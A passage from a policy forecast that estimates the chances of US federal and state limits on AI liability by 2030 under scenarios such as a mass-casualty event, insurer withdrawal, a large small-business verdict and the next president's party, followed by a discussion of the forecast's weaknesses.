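- An insurance withdrawal means that most of the ten largest American business insurers exclude AI harm from their standard small-business policies.
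- A large verdict means a judgment of more than $5 million against a business with fewer than 50 employees, over something its AI agent did.

The Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, so a new president will almost certainly take office in January 2029. The baseline already accounts for this, so the last two columns show the effect of the winner's party.

| Limit by end of 2030 | Baseline | Mass-casualty event | Insurance withdrawal | Large verdict | Democratic president | Republican president |
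| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal dollar ceiling | 5% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Federal safe harbor | 9% | 7% | 13% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| State safe harbor | 35% | 25% | 45% | 42% | 35% | 35% |
| Required developer insurance | 15% | 35% | 10% | 16% | 18% | 12% |
| Limit protecting users | 10% | 8% | 18% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Federal preemption of injury suits | 14% | 18% | 21% | 18% | 11% | 17% |

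A mass-casualty event would make immunity for developers harder to defend but a ceiling on liability easier to pass, because Congress might fear that the claims would bankrupt a company the country depended on. The chance of a ceiling might reach 18 percent if a terrorist had used the model, since the developer would resemble the airlines after the September 11 attacks, but it might be 6 percent if the model had acted on its own, since the developer would look like the culprit. The 12 percent in the table assumes the two cases are equally likely. The chance of required insurance would rise the most, since victims would have just learned whether the developer could pay.

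Insurers withdrew coverage before the malpractice cap of 1975 and the state limits of the mid-1980s. A similar withdrawal from AI coverage would bring small-business owners into the campaign for limits and give legislators a deadline. It would also make mandatory insurance for developers less likely, because a legislature can't sensibly make companies buy coverage that nobody sells. The main exception is a government that provides the coverage itself, as Congress did for nuclear reactors.

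A ruinous verdict against a small business would help users most, since ordinary people could easily identify with a shop owner who had lost everything because of an AI assistant. But the owner might well blame the developer, so the federal numbers would move only slightly.

The president's party has a limited effect, because either party would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and state legislatures can act without the president. A Republican president would be somewhat more open to protecting the industry, and the next Treasury secretary would not be bound by what Bessent told Congress.

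If one of the first three events happened in 2027, the 2028 probabilities would change in roughly the same proportions. The exception is the probability of a federal ceiling after a mass-casualty event, which would rise from 1 percent to about 5 percent because Congress can act quickly after a disaster. The 2028 election would barely affect the 2028 probabilities because the winner takes office in January 2029.

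### How the forecast could go wrong

Seventeen cases are too few to separate the effects of public sympathy, price shocks and compensation, which often occurred together. The sample is also skewed toward well-known limits that passed, and it omits proposals that failed with little notice. Congress has never enacted a nationwide cap on malpractice damages, for instance, even though doctors were popular enough to win caps in many states. Including more such failures would make a federal limit for AI look less likely.

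Including two other omitted laws would instead raise the starting estimate for AI from 18 percent to about 23 percent. In 1999, Congress restricted lawsuits over expected Year 2000 computer date failures, and in 2005 it shielded makers of emergency medicines such as pandemic vaccines. The 1999 law is also the closest precedent for software, and it passed before most of the expected harm could occur.

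Nearly all the cases are American, and the one treaty regime in the table matters mainly for how the Senate and American courts treated it. Countries with public health insurance and small or no jury awards have different reasons to limit lawsuits. The European Union has just stopped allowing caps on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect, while American states have kept many of their caps.

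The column on identification is the weakest part of the table. Nobody polled voters in 1927 on whether they pictured themselves as the driver or the passenger, so the labels come from speeches, campaigns and, too often, the result. The table lists plane owners as customers who wanted cheaper planes, but their own lawyer said "We are the victims". If their bill had failed, they could easily have been labeled victims and the case counted as a success for the theory. To test the theory fairly, pollsters would have to ask people whether they picture themselves as the victim, the user or the developer before a legislature votes on an AI liability limit, then see whether the answers predict the vote.

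Low probabilities are also hard to check. If Congress passes no ceiling by 2030, forecasts of 1 percent and 10 percent will both look right. The six forecasts are easier to judge together. Their 2030 probabilities add up to 0.88, so on average slightly fewer than one of the six events should happen. It would be unsurprising if none did. If three or more happen without a disaster or an insurance crisis, the probabilities were probably too low.
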